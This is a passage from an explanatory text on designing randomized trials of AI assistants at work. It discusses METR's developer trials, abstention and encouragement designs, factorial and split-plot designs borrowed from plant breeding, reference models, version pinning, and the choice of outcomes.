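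According to METR (2026), the main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to join a trial that would rule it out for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably contributed. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber.

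Suppose a developer has six routine tasks that take two hours each without AI, and four larger ones that take five hours each. AI shortens the routine tasks by 10 per cent and the larger ones by 80 per cent. All ten would take 32 hours without AI and 14.8 with it, a saving of 54 per cent. If the developer submits only the routine tasks, the trial will estimate a saving of 10 per cent. That estimate is correct for the tasks in the trial, because the trial assigned AI to them at random, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

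Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. This problem is more serious because it biases the comparison between the two groups of tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks in the group without AI, the remaining ones are shorter on average, which makes work with AI look slower than it is.

Agents also made the outcome harder to measure. Developers often did something else while an agent worked on a task, and some found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are likely a lower bound, but it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

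In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing work might matter. TFD found that AI saved 6 per cent of developers' time over the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25 per cent. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the high end of those observed, TFD estimated a saving of 20 per cent.

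TFD uses assumptions that favour AI and presents the figure only as a rough guide. Half is probably too high a share, since METR's 30 to 50 per cent is the share of developers who withheld any tasks. But the missing tasks may have been unlike any in the sample. For the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks, AI would have cut the time by 90 per cent, and reweighting the submitted tasks cannot recover a saving that large.

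### METR's new designs and later results

METR listed six ways to continue, three of which keep a randomized comparison with a group that has no AI. Shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop them from withholding tasks, but the task would no longer be part of their own work. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer either always or never has AI. That would reduce the incentive to choose tasks selectively, but a developer who won't do half of her work without AI is unlikely to agree to do all of it without AI. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences in speed between developers would no longer cancel out.

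The other three proposals are observational data, questionnaires, and tests of how well AI agents complete tasks on their own. METR had already tried one kind of observational data in February 2026, when one of its researchers used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain.

In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work, and the median respondent reported being three times as fast. Median answers about the value of the work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured effects in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

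The gain in speed differs from the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours writing a report. With AI she finishes it in six, and spends the other two building a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. She works 8/6, or 1.3, times as fast on her old task, and 28/8, or 3.5, times as fast on everything she now does. But she would never have spent 20 hours on the dashboard, and if it is worth half a report, the value of her day has risen by a factor of 1.5. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) presents a general model in which the gain in value falls between the speedups on the old and new sets of tasks. If a trial lets people choose their tasks, its result will therefore depend on whether they choose as if they will have AI.

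METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), a pilot of the fixed-task design, avoided the problem of refusal by giving every participant AI. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows that participants will accept random assignment between two models, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

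METR has also studied AI's effect without a control group, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks inside the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed internal performance data, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. That figure is a judgement about what would have happened without AI, which a control group would have measured. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

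### Encouraging some people to use AI

When everyone already has access to AI, an experimenter can use an encouragement design. A random half of the staff might get reminders, a demonstration or a better licence, and nobody has to stop using AI. The effect is calculated in the same way as for an offer. Suppose 60 per cent of the agency's caseworkers already use AI, reminders raise this to 80 per cent in the group that gets them, and that group decides an average of 0.4 more claims per caseworker a week. For the caseworkers who used AI because of the reminders, the effect is 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or two more claims a week.

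The small difference in take-up is again the weakness. The agency would need about 19,600 caseworkers to detect an average gain of 0.4 claims, 25 times as many as it would need if the lottery completely determined who used AI.

The type of encouragement also matters. A training course might bring in new users and also teach existing users to write better prompts. If it added half a claim each for the 60 per cent who already used AI, the average gain would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the estimated effect of AI would be 3.5 claims instead of two. A plain reminder is less likely to cause this error, but it will probably persuade fewer people to use AI.

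### Paying people to stop

The opposite approach is to recruit people who already use AI and pay a random group of them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users in the spring and summer of 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. They say they studied withdrawal because experiments that introduce people to AI measure its effects only on new users, and because people who have never used it are becoming hard to find.

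Both groups installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. The extension also checked participants' ChatGPT histories, which include conversations on their phones. The control group abstained for one day so that its experience of the study would be similar to the other group's. This was meant to make participants less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find, or to drop out because they disliked their assigned group.

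Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028). The 14-day group also reported more social support and meeting more people in person, but no significant change in working time, mood or general well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that during the trial they asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally ask AI for, such as recipes or ideas for work.

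The finding is plausible but fragile. The p-value is well above the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for novel claims. About 26 per cent of the control group did not complete the final survey of the abstention period, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, who stood to receive an 80-dollar bonus. The researchers handled missing answers by assuming that dropouts would have answered like people with similar recorded data who stayed. Expectancy is a greater concern here than in METR's trial because it could produce the result on its own. People who have heard that screens make us lonely might well report feeling less lonely after two weeks without a chatbot.

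Compliance was fairly good. Among those who completed the final survey, 81 per cent of the 14-day group and 92 per cent of the control group kept to their assigned period. Dividing the effect by 0.81 would not correctly estimate the effect of full abstinence. The formula for compliers assumes that people either get the treatment or don't, but someone who sent one message on the twelfth day counts as breaking the rules despite having gone without AI for most of the fortnight.

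Paying people to go without AI doesn't fully solve the problem of refusal. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which excluded those who value it most. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Such hypothetical answers are unreliable, but if they are even roughly right, a control group of programmers would be very expensive. METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

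### Why withdrawal differs from introduction

It is tempting to read an abstention trial backwards and conclude that if people become less lonely when they stop using AI, starting to use it made them lonelier. The two effects involve different comparisons:

effect of introduction = result with AI − result of someone who has never had it

effect of withdrawal = result with AI − result of someone who has just lost it.

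Taking AI away has the same size of effect as introducing it only if people who lose it then perform as they would have if they had never had it. Suppose a caseworker decided 40 claims a week before she had an assistant and decides 43 with it. If she has stopped keeping up with the regulations because the assistant looks them up, she may manage only 38 when the agency takes it away. Withdrawal then reduces her output by five claims a week, although introduction added only three. If she has instead learned better ways of working, as the call-centre agents seem to have done, she may still decide 41, a drop of only two.

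A short withdrawal also has effects of its own. People who know they will have AI back in a fortnight can postpone the tasks they find hardest without it, which they couldn't do if AI had never existed. In the loneliness trial, the change might come partly from the novelty of a fortnight's break. The groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial, although the ChatGPT records that participants shared showed no significant difference in use by then. If AI use caused loneliness directly, the difference should have shrunk as people went back to using AI. Participants may have formed new social habits, or dropout and expectations may have distorted the later survey.

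The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but daily minutes of use made no detectable difference. This would fit with people's routines changing slowly as they come to depend on AI. But nobody randomized when people started using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

An agency deciding whether to renew its AI assistant licences needs to know the effect of withdrawing the assistant, which it can estimate by pausing access for a random group of offices. But a study in which regular users elsewhere go without an assistant for two weeks is poor evidence of the effect of introducing one at an agency that has never had it.

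## Comparing many versions of a system that keeps changing

An agency that decides to keep its assistant still has to choose among versions of it. The supplier may offer several models, answers with or without citations, and different staff training, and may replace any of these within months. Plant breeders have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they compare hundreds of new varieties at a time with only a few plots for each. Breeders start with designs that test several things in one trial.

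### Two questions, one set of caseworkers

Suppose the agency wants to know whether the assistant should cite the regulation behind each suggestion, and whether caseworkers should get a day's training. It could run a separate trial for each question, or answer both in one trial with a factorial design, which randomly assigns each person to one of the four combinations of the two factors. Piepho recounts that Fisher and Mackenzie analysed a factorial experiment in 1923, with potato varieties and manures as the factors.

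Here are invented results for 1,000 caseworkers who all have the assistant, with 250 in each combination:

| | No training | Training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without citations | 41 | 43 | +2 |
| With citations | 42 | 46 | +4 |
| Effect of citations | +1 | +3 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. It is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 claims a week for citations and (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for training. The interaction is the difference between the effect of citations with training and their effect without it, 3 − 1 = 2, so citations help more when people have learned how to use them.

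The agency uses all 1,000 caseworkers to estimate each main effect. Someone with both citations and training counts among the 500 with citations when the agency estimates the effect of citations, and among the 500 with training when it estimates the effect of training. Half of the caseworkers with citations and half of those without have had training, so training doesn't bias the comparison between them. Each main effect therefore has the standard error of a trial of 1,000 people, which is 0.63 claims. Two separate trials of 500 would each have had a standard error of 0.89 claims, and matching the precision of the factorial design would have taken 2,000 people in total.

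The interaction has a standard error of 1.26, so this trial can't distinguish an interaction of two claims from zero. The main effect of citations, a gain of two claims, applies to an agency that trains half its staff. If the agency will train everyone, the relevant gain is three claims, and only the 500 trained caseworkers provide a direct estimate of it. An agency that has already decided to train everyone should therefore do so in the trial too, and use the whole sample to test citations.

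### Leaving out some combinations

Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so five features give 32 and seven give 128. The agency wouldn't need more caseworkers, since it would still estimate each main effect by comparing half of them with the other half. But somebody has to build and check every combination before caseworkers use it on real claims. A fractional design reduces this work by testing only some of the combinations.

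Suppose the agency adds a third feature, a label that shows how confident the assistant is, and tests four of the eight combinations:

| Citations | Training | Label | Mean claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 41 |
| Yes | No | No | 42 |
| No | Yes | No | 43 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 46 |

The label has no effect in this example, so the means are the same as before. But the agency would estimate its effect as

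(41 + 46)/2 − (42 + 43)/2 = 1 claim.

This claim comes from the interaction between citations and training. Caseworkers have the label exactly when they have both citations and training or neither, so no analysis of these four groups can separate the label's effect from that interaction. Statisticians call such effects aliases.

Aliasing does less harm when the trial runs a larger fraction of the possible combinations. With five features, a well-chosen set of 16 combinations mixes each main effect only with the interaction among the other four features, which is usually negligible. A trial of seven features in eight combinations mixes each main effect with several two-way interactions. Such a trial can help find features worth a closer look, but the agency shouldn't adopt a feature on that evidence alone. If the features are simple software switches that need no separate review, the agency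 can avoid aliasing by running all the combinations.

### Training by office, software by caseworker

Training may be practical only for a whole office, while the software can give each caseworker a different version. Farmers face the same problem when they can irrigate only large areas but can sow a different variety on each small plot. They use a split-plot design, which assigns one factor to large plots and the other to smaller plots within them.

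At the agency, 20 randomly chosen offices get training and 20 don't. Within every office, half the caseworkers get citations. The two factors now have different experimental units, so their estimates have different errors:

| Effect | Comparison | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 offices with 20 others | 0.94 |
| Citations | Caseworkers within the same office | 0.62 |
| Interaction | Effect of citations in trained and untrained offices | 1.23 |

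Differences between offices add error to the estimate for training but cancel out of the estimate for citations. They also cancel out of the interaction, which compares two differences that are each measured within offices. An analyst who used 0.63 for training as well would make the mistake that the agency's A/A tests revealed.

The difference is much larger for claimants' satisfaction, where 60 of the 100 units of variance lay between offices. The standard error would be about 2.5 points for training and 0.4 for citations.

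### Nine ways to talk to a chatbot

A 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI used a factorial design to study loneliness and dependence among chatbot users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, and OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives many of its details. Participants received specially configured ChatGPT accounts and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

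One factor was the mode of interaction, which was text, a voice with a neutral manner or a voice with a more engaging one. The two manners came from different system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The other factor was the type of conversation. Some participants got a daily personal topic, such as their most treasured memories, others got a practical one, such as saving money, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the two factors gave nine conditions. The researchers also randomly assigned one of two voices, one resembling a man's and the other a woman's.

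The study was completed by 981 people, or about 109 per condition. Comparing two groups of 109 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more, before any adjustment for people's starting levels. But each mode had about 327 people across the three types of conversation, so the smallest detectable difference between two modes was about 0.22 standard deviations. The factorial design gave the researchers the same precision for comparing conversation types without recruiting anyone else.

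In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people assigned to either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, after adjusting for how long they used it. But participants chose how long to talk after they knew their condition, and if the condition affected that choice, adjusting for time can make the groups less comparable. The heaviest tenth of users most often had the engaging voice and no set topic, which suggests that the condition did affect time spent. In a revised version from October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

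Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who had less social contact at the start used it slightly more. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes harm by adding a daily time limit as a third factor.

All nine groups in the trial used a chatbot, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* lists the lack of a group without one among the things to improve. On average, participants were less lonely and socialized less after four weeks, but without that comparison the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Attrition is also a concern, since fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited finished. People with a voice mode could still type, which would have made the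 modes look more alike.

Even so, randomization cast doubt on whether voice caused a difference seen in OpenAI's data from ordinary use, where voice users' conversations contained more signs of emotional engagement than text users' conversations. The trial found no clear evidence of this difference when people were randomly assigned to voice or text, so people looking for emotional engagement probably choose voice more often.

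### Check varieties and reference models

A factorial trial compares versions that exist at the same time. Comparing this spring's version with next autumn's is harder, because the caseload and the caseworkers' skills may change in between. Plant breeders deal with similar changes between trials by growing familiar standards, called check varieties, in trial after trial. They judge each new variety by its difference from the check in the same trial.

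The AI counterpart is a reference model that the agency keeps unchanged and gives to a random group of caseworkers in every trial. Suppose claims are harder in autumn:

| Trial | Reference | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, version A | 42 | 44 | +2 |
| Autumn, version B | 38 | 42 | +4 |

Measured against the reference, version B is better than A by two claims, but without the reference, A would seem better by two. If each trial has 500 people in each group, the standard error of the indirect comparison through the reference is √(0.63² + 0.63²), or 0.89 claims.

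When a trial tests several new versions at once, the reference group should be larger than the others because every comparison uses it. For k new versions, the best size is √k times that of each other group. With four new versions and 1,000 caseworkers, the reference group would get about 333 caseworkers and each new version about 167. This lowers the standard error of each comparison with the reference group by only about 5% relative to equal groups, so equal groups are nearly as good.

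A reference is especially valuable when improvements are small and frequent. Suppose the supplier releases ten updates, each worth half a claim a week. A trial of 1,000 that compared each update with its predecessor would usually show no significant difference, although the total gain is five claims a week. Comparing the tenth update with the original version would easily show the gain. A series of small losses could go unnoticed in the same way. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

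The indirect comparison assumes that version A would also have beaten the reference by two claims in autumn. If A's advantage grows when claims are hard, the comparison underrates A. A reference can also get worse without changing, for example when it keeps citing regulations that the government has replaced. Wheat varieties get worse in a similar way, as new strains of disease overcome their resistance. A supplier may also stop running an old model.

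The agency can prepare for this by including the old reference and its successor in the same trial before it drops the old one. But each such link adds error. If the comparison between two distant versions passes through four trials with a standard error of 0.63 each, its standard error is 1.26. Keeping two references and retiring them at different times gives the agency more than one way to link old and new trials.

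A group without AI can serve the same purpose, and METR's two trials with software developers both had such a condition. It stopped working as a standard when developers began to withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Participants in METR's pilot of a fixed research task accepted an older model, Opus 4.6, so an old model may be a more practical standard than no AI. Opus 4.6 would become a check variety for later models if METR included it in later rounds.

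### Hundreds of varieties, few plots each

Early in a breeding programme, a breeder may have only enough seed to grow each new line on one plot at each site. With only one plot, the breeder can't tell whether a high yield comes from the line or the soil. In the 1950s, the statistician Walter Federer proposed the augmented design, in which the breeder repeats a few check varieties in every block and fills the remaining plots with new lines, one plot each. The checks show how good the soil is in each block and how much yields vary by chance.

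*The construction of augmented designs in square arrays* (2025) reports that these checks can take up 15 to 25 per cent of the plots, though the breeder may have no interest in the checks themselves. If there is enough seed, a partially replicated design makes better use of most of those plots by growing some of the new lines twice. Two plots of the same line differ only because of soil and chance, so the difference between them measures the error.

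Piepho gives an example with 1,000 lines in five environments. Each trial duplicates a different 200 lines, so it needs 1,200 plots. Over the five trials, every line gets six plots, one in each environment plus a second in one of them. An augmented design with a fifth of its plots given to checks would need 1,250 plots per environment and provide only five plots of each line. Breeders often still include a few checks in partially replicated trials to compare the new lines with established varieties.

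The shortage is different for AI. A supplier can copy a version for any number of users, but an agency has only so many caseworkers. It therefore has to decide how many versions to try and how many people to give each one. Breeders approach this choice through heritability, the share of the variation in measured averages that reflects real differences:

H² = variance of true differences ÷ (variance of true differences + error variance of one average).

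Suppose the true effects of possible versions have a standard deviation of 1.5 claims and follow a bell curve. The agency divides its 1,000 caseworkers equally among the versions it tests and then adopts the one with the highest average:

| Versions | Caseworkers each | H² | Apparent lead of the winner | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.18 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.53 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
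| 5 | 200 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Both leads are measured in claims per week above the average version. With 100 versions, the winner is usually one that happened to get fast caseworkers, and its apparent lead is more than five times its true lead. With 5 versions, the agency measures each one well but has few to choose from. Testing 20 works better than testing 5 or 100, though the best number depends on how much the versions really differ. In every case, the agency should retest the leading versions on new groups before it trusts their scores.

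Some breeders go further with sparse testing, in which each line grows in only some of the environments. They use its relatives' results, along with pedigrees or genetic data, to predict how a line would do in the other environments. Versions of an assistant are similarly related if they share features. If 32 versions cover every combination of five features, each version has only about 31 users, but about 500 users have each feature. The agency can use the main effects to predict how a combination will perform if the interactions are small.

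Agencies could also gain by coordinating their trials. Piepho describes how breeders in Europe usually submit a new variety to the testing authority of only one country, so national trials have few varieties in common. Piepho and Malik compared several trial designs for maize in Germany and Poland. The most efficient design included every variety in every trial in both countries, with fewer plots per variety at each place. Similarly, if two benefits agencies use AI assistants from different suppliers, they might learn more if each agency tested both assistants, even with smaller groups.

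### When the supplier changes the model

A version may change during a trial, because the supplier can update the model, the system prompt, the safety filters or the tools available to the model. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about planning an experiment with public models that could run code and install software. One of these models later began to refuse more requests, and its earlier snapshot was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues describe nine challenges, and they regard only this kind of change as native to language models.

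What the trial estimates then depends on who gets the change. Suppose a trial lasts twelve weeks, and the assistant adds two claims a week until the supplier replaces the model for everyone after week eight. The new model adds five. The average effect over the trial is

(8 × 2 + 4 × 5)/12 = 3 claims.

The comparison with the control group is still fair, but three claims is the effect of having this changing service during those twelve weeks, not the effect of either model. If the supplier updates some offices before others, caseworkers in the treatment group have different treatments at the same time, and differences between those offices may reflect the update.

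An agency that knows the date of the change can estimate the effect separately before and after it. But it can't attribute the increase from two claims to five to the new model, since caseworkers may also have become better at using the assistant. To tell these explanations apart, the agency would need to have kept a randomly chosen group on the old model.

Version pinning prevents the problem by keeping the version the same throughout the trial. The practitioners wanted suppliers to guarantee fixed versions, give models and their configurations explicit identifiers, and let researchers use old snapshots, if necessary in a secure environment. Pinning only the model isn't enough if the filters or the system prompt can still change. Features that adapt to each user are harder to hold constant. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, ChatGPT's memory was on, so participants in the same condition could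 end up with increasingly different chatbots.

If a supplier doesn't offer version pinning, the agency can give the assistant the same set of old claims every night and look for sudden changes in its answers. This may reveal when an update occurred, though it won't hold the treatment constant.

Pinning also makes a trial less realistic. An agency that pays for a subscription will get the updates, including any that make the assistant worse, so a trial of a frozen version doesn't measure what the agency is buying. If it can run three groups, it could give one no assistant, one the pinned version and one whatever the supplier currently provides. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the updates. With 333 people in each group, every comparison has a standard error of about 0.77 claims.

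### Results that outlive the model

A supplier may withdraw the version being tested before the trial ends. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but a new trial needs new participants. Even the first trial's result is often imprecise, because many trials are small. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

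The size of an effect is probably the part of a trial's result that goes out of date fastest. METR's estimate for experienced developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup in less than a year. Part of such a change can come from users as they gain practice. One practitioner suggested that a complete novice might gain little from a model at first and much more from the same model after six months.

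Findings that depend mainly on people or institutions are more likely to last. One example is the crowding in the Danish trial of job-search advice. A better algorithm might spread applicants more evenly, but it would not create more vacancies. People may also keep misjudging how much time AI saves them, even if the direction of the error changes.

An experimenter can test durability directly by varying the model within the trial. Suppose the agency randomly assigns each caseworker to one of three models and trains half of those using each model. If training helps about equally with all three, it is more plausible that it will help with a fourth. The evidence would be limited, because the estimated effect of training with any one model has a standard error of about 1.1 claims, and three models are few from which to generalize to future ones.

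The agency can also reuse its estimates of how much caseworkers vary, how much colleagues resemble each other and how strongly one quarter's output correlates with the next. These patterns come largely from the work itself. They may change once everyone uses AI, but the estimates are a better starting point for planning the next trial than a guess.

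## Choosing outcomes, including slow effects and rare harms

A trial compares versions of an assistant only on the outcomes that the experimenters chose to measure. Farm experimenters could weigh the wheat, but the benefits agency counts correctly decided claims, and someone has to judge which decisions are correct. The count also leaves out how long claimants waited, whether they understood their letters, and how well caseworkers still know the regulations.

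Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to represent, and random assignment does not improve it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of AI-written summaries of patients' records. A trial could show that the summaries save doctors time on documentation without showing that they preserve clinical meaning. A summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" may still read well, but it may lead a later doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs.

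Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which 42 per cent of GPT-4's summaries contained invented statements and 47 per cent left out clinically relevant information, although the average potential harm was low. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but we can't find out from a trial that measures only time.

### Speed and quality

Many trials measure time because computers record it automatically. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomized trial of two AI scribes with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. The scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. One scribe, Nabla, reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with usual practice (confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent). The other, DAX, had no significant effect. Physicians used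 the scribes in only about a third of visits, and they did not strongly agree that the notes were as good as their own.

Somebody has to read the documents to measure their quality, preferably without knowing who wrote them. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital did this for 292 pairs of summaries. The total scores did not differ, with a median of 14 out of 15 for both kinds. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences offset each other in the total. The total is therefore misleading if a missing diagnosis matters more than a wordy paragraph. Both reviewers trusted 96 per cent of the physicians' summaries and 85 per cent of the AI's.

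The Dutch hospital compared finished documents and did not test what happens when doctors edit the AI's drafts. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital that measured time and quality for edited drafts. Doctors with AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster on average, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, and they took longer to complete referrals. Only 17 doctors completed the trial, and they worked on simulated records.

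A small trial can easily find no significant difference in quality when quality has in fact declined. The agency should decide in advance how large a decline it could accept, and test whether the true decline is smaller than that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose 4 per cent of decisions are wrong without the assistant, and the agency could accept at most 5 per cent. If the assistant really makes no difference, the agency has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a one-point increase if it audits about

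2.8² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 6,000

claims in each group. It would need more if some caseworkers make many more errors than others.

### Reports and records

The developers in METR's trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Lobentanzer describes a similar mismatch among 252 physicians with AI scribes. About 87 per cent thought their documentation time had fallen, but physicians' perceptions had no overall association with the change in their recorded time.

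Asking people how much time AI saved them requires them to guess how long the work would have taken without it, a potential outcome that nobody observes. It is better to ask both groups the same question about something that happened, such as when they stopped work yesterday, and compare their answers. Some outcomes, such as loneliness, can be measured only by self-report, which makes the expectancy effect hard to avoid.

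Records can mislead too. In an observational study of DAX that Lobentanzer reviews, documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, but clinicians spent significantly more time in the records system after hours. An analyst who looked only at documentation time would have reported a saving. AI can also change what a record means. A long, detailed letter used to be some evidence that a caseworker had studied the claim, but an AI assistant can now write one in seconds.

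### Testing several outcomes

Measuring more outcomes gives a fuller picture but creates more chances of a false positive, as testing many subgroups does. Suppose the agency tests five outcomes. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for each. Two common alternatives, the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods, rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a different limit:

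| Outcome | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims correctly decided | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Time per claim | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Clarity of letters | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| Staff satisfaction | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Successful appeals | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts only the first result. Holm starts at the top and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it accepts the first two. Both methods keep the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less, and Holm never accepts fewer results than Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the lowest row in which the p-value is within its limit and accepts every result down to and including that row, here four results. It allows some false positives but is designed to keep their expected share of the accepted results below 5 per cent.

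The correction requires a larger sample. With a threshold of 0.01, the agency's simplest trial would need about 1,170 caseworkers to detect a gain of two claims, up from 785. The agency can avoid this by naming one primary outcome before the trial and treating the others as supporting evidence.

These corrections suit claims of benefit better than warnings of harm. If successful appeals had risen with a p-value of 0.03, the agency should have investigated, even though the increase would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction.

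### A year-long trial of a chatbot for mothers

Most trials of AI last days or weeks. A trial by Norell and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, followed 400 pregnant women and new parents in the United States for a year. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants belonged to racial and ethnic minorities. Half got access to Rosie, a chatbot for questions about maternal health, and the other half joined a monthly children's book club. Rosie's users earned 50 cents per question, up to 45 dollars, and nearly all asked at least one.

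The primary outcomes were scores on two standard questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-9 for depression. After twelve months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on anxiety (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on depression (−1.05 to 0.59). The trial also found no significant effect on emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep.

The intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit in this population unlikely, but the participants had little room to improve. The GAD-7 runs from 0 to 21, and the median score at the start was 2, so half of them could not have improved by more than two points. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people with serious anxiety or depression. A trial of another chatbot, Therabot, enrolled 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by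 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the control group. That control group was on a waiting list, whereas the control group in the Rosie trial received books and optional contact with staff, which may have helped them.

One secondary result in the Rosie trial suggested harm. Among participants who were pregnant when they enrolled, the chatbot group reported 40 per cent more pregnancy complications (confidence interval 2 to 92 per cent). This implies a p-value of about 0.04, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the five secondary outcomes that Gallagher lists. The result did not appear in the analyses that used all the follow-up surveys. Norell and colleagues suggest chance as one explanation, and another is that Rosie made people more aware of symptoms and so more likely to report them. Medical records might have shown whether complications rose or only the reporting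 of them, but all the outcomes were self-reported.

A much smaller pilot trial of a Spanish version would have looked like a success without its control group. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, anxiety fell significantly among 15 chatbot users, by 2.0 points over three months (p = 0.02). But it also fell by 1.5 points among the 13 members of the book club control group, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.65).

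### From tasks to institutions

An assistant can speed up a task with little or no increase in what the institution produces. Suppose drafting takes a fifth of the time a caseworker spends on each claim, and the assistant halves it. The time per claim falls by 10 per cent, so she could decide at most 11 per cent more claims, or about 44 a week instead of 40. But if each claim also needs a medical report, and doctors supply only 41 reports per caseworker per week, she can complete only 41 claims.

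National surveys suggest that many gains disappear in this way. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a research brief from the International Labour Organization, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) conclude that task-level gains have not yet appeared as higher measured output, earnings or working hours. In a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, AI users saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their active working time, but those who saved more time did not generally produce much more. Workers spent part of the saved time on breaks and other leisure at work. Danish workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their hours, but administrative records showed no detectable effect on earnings or hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect from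 AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

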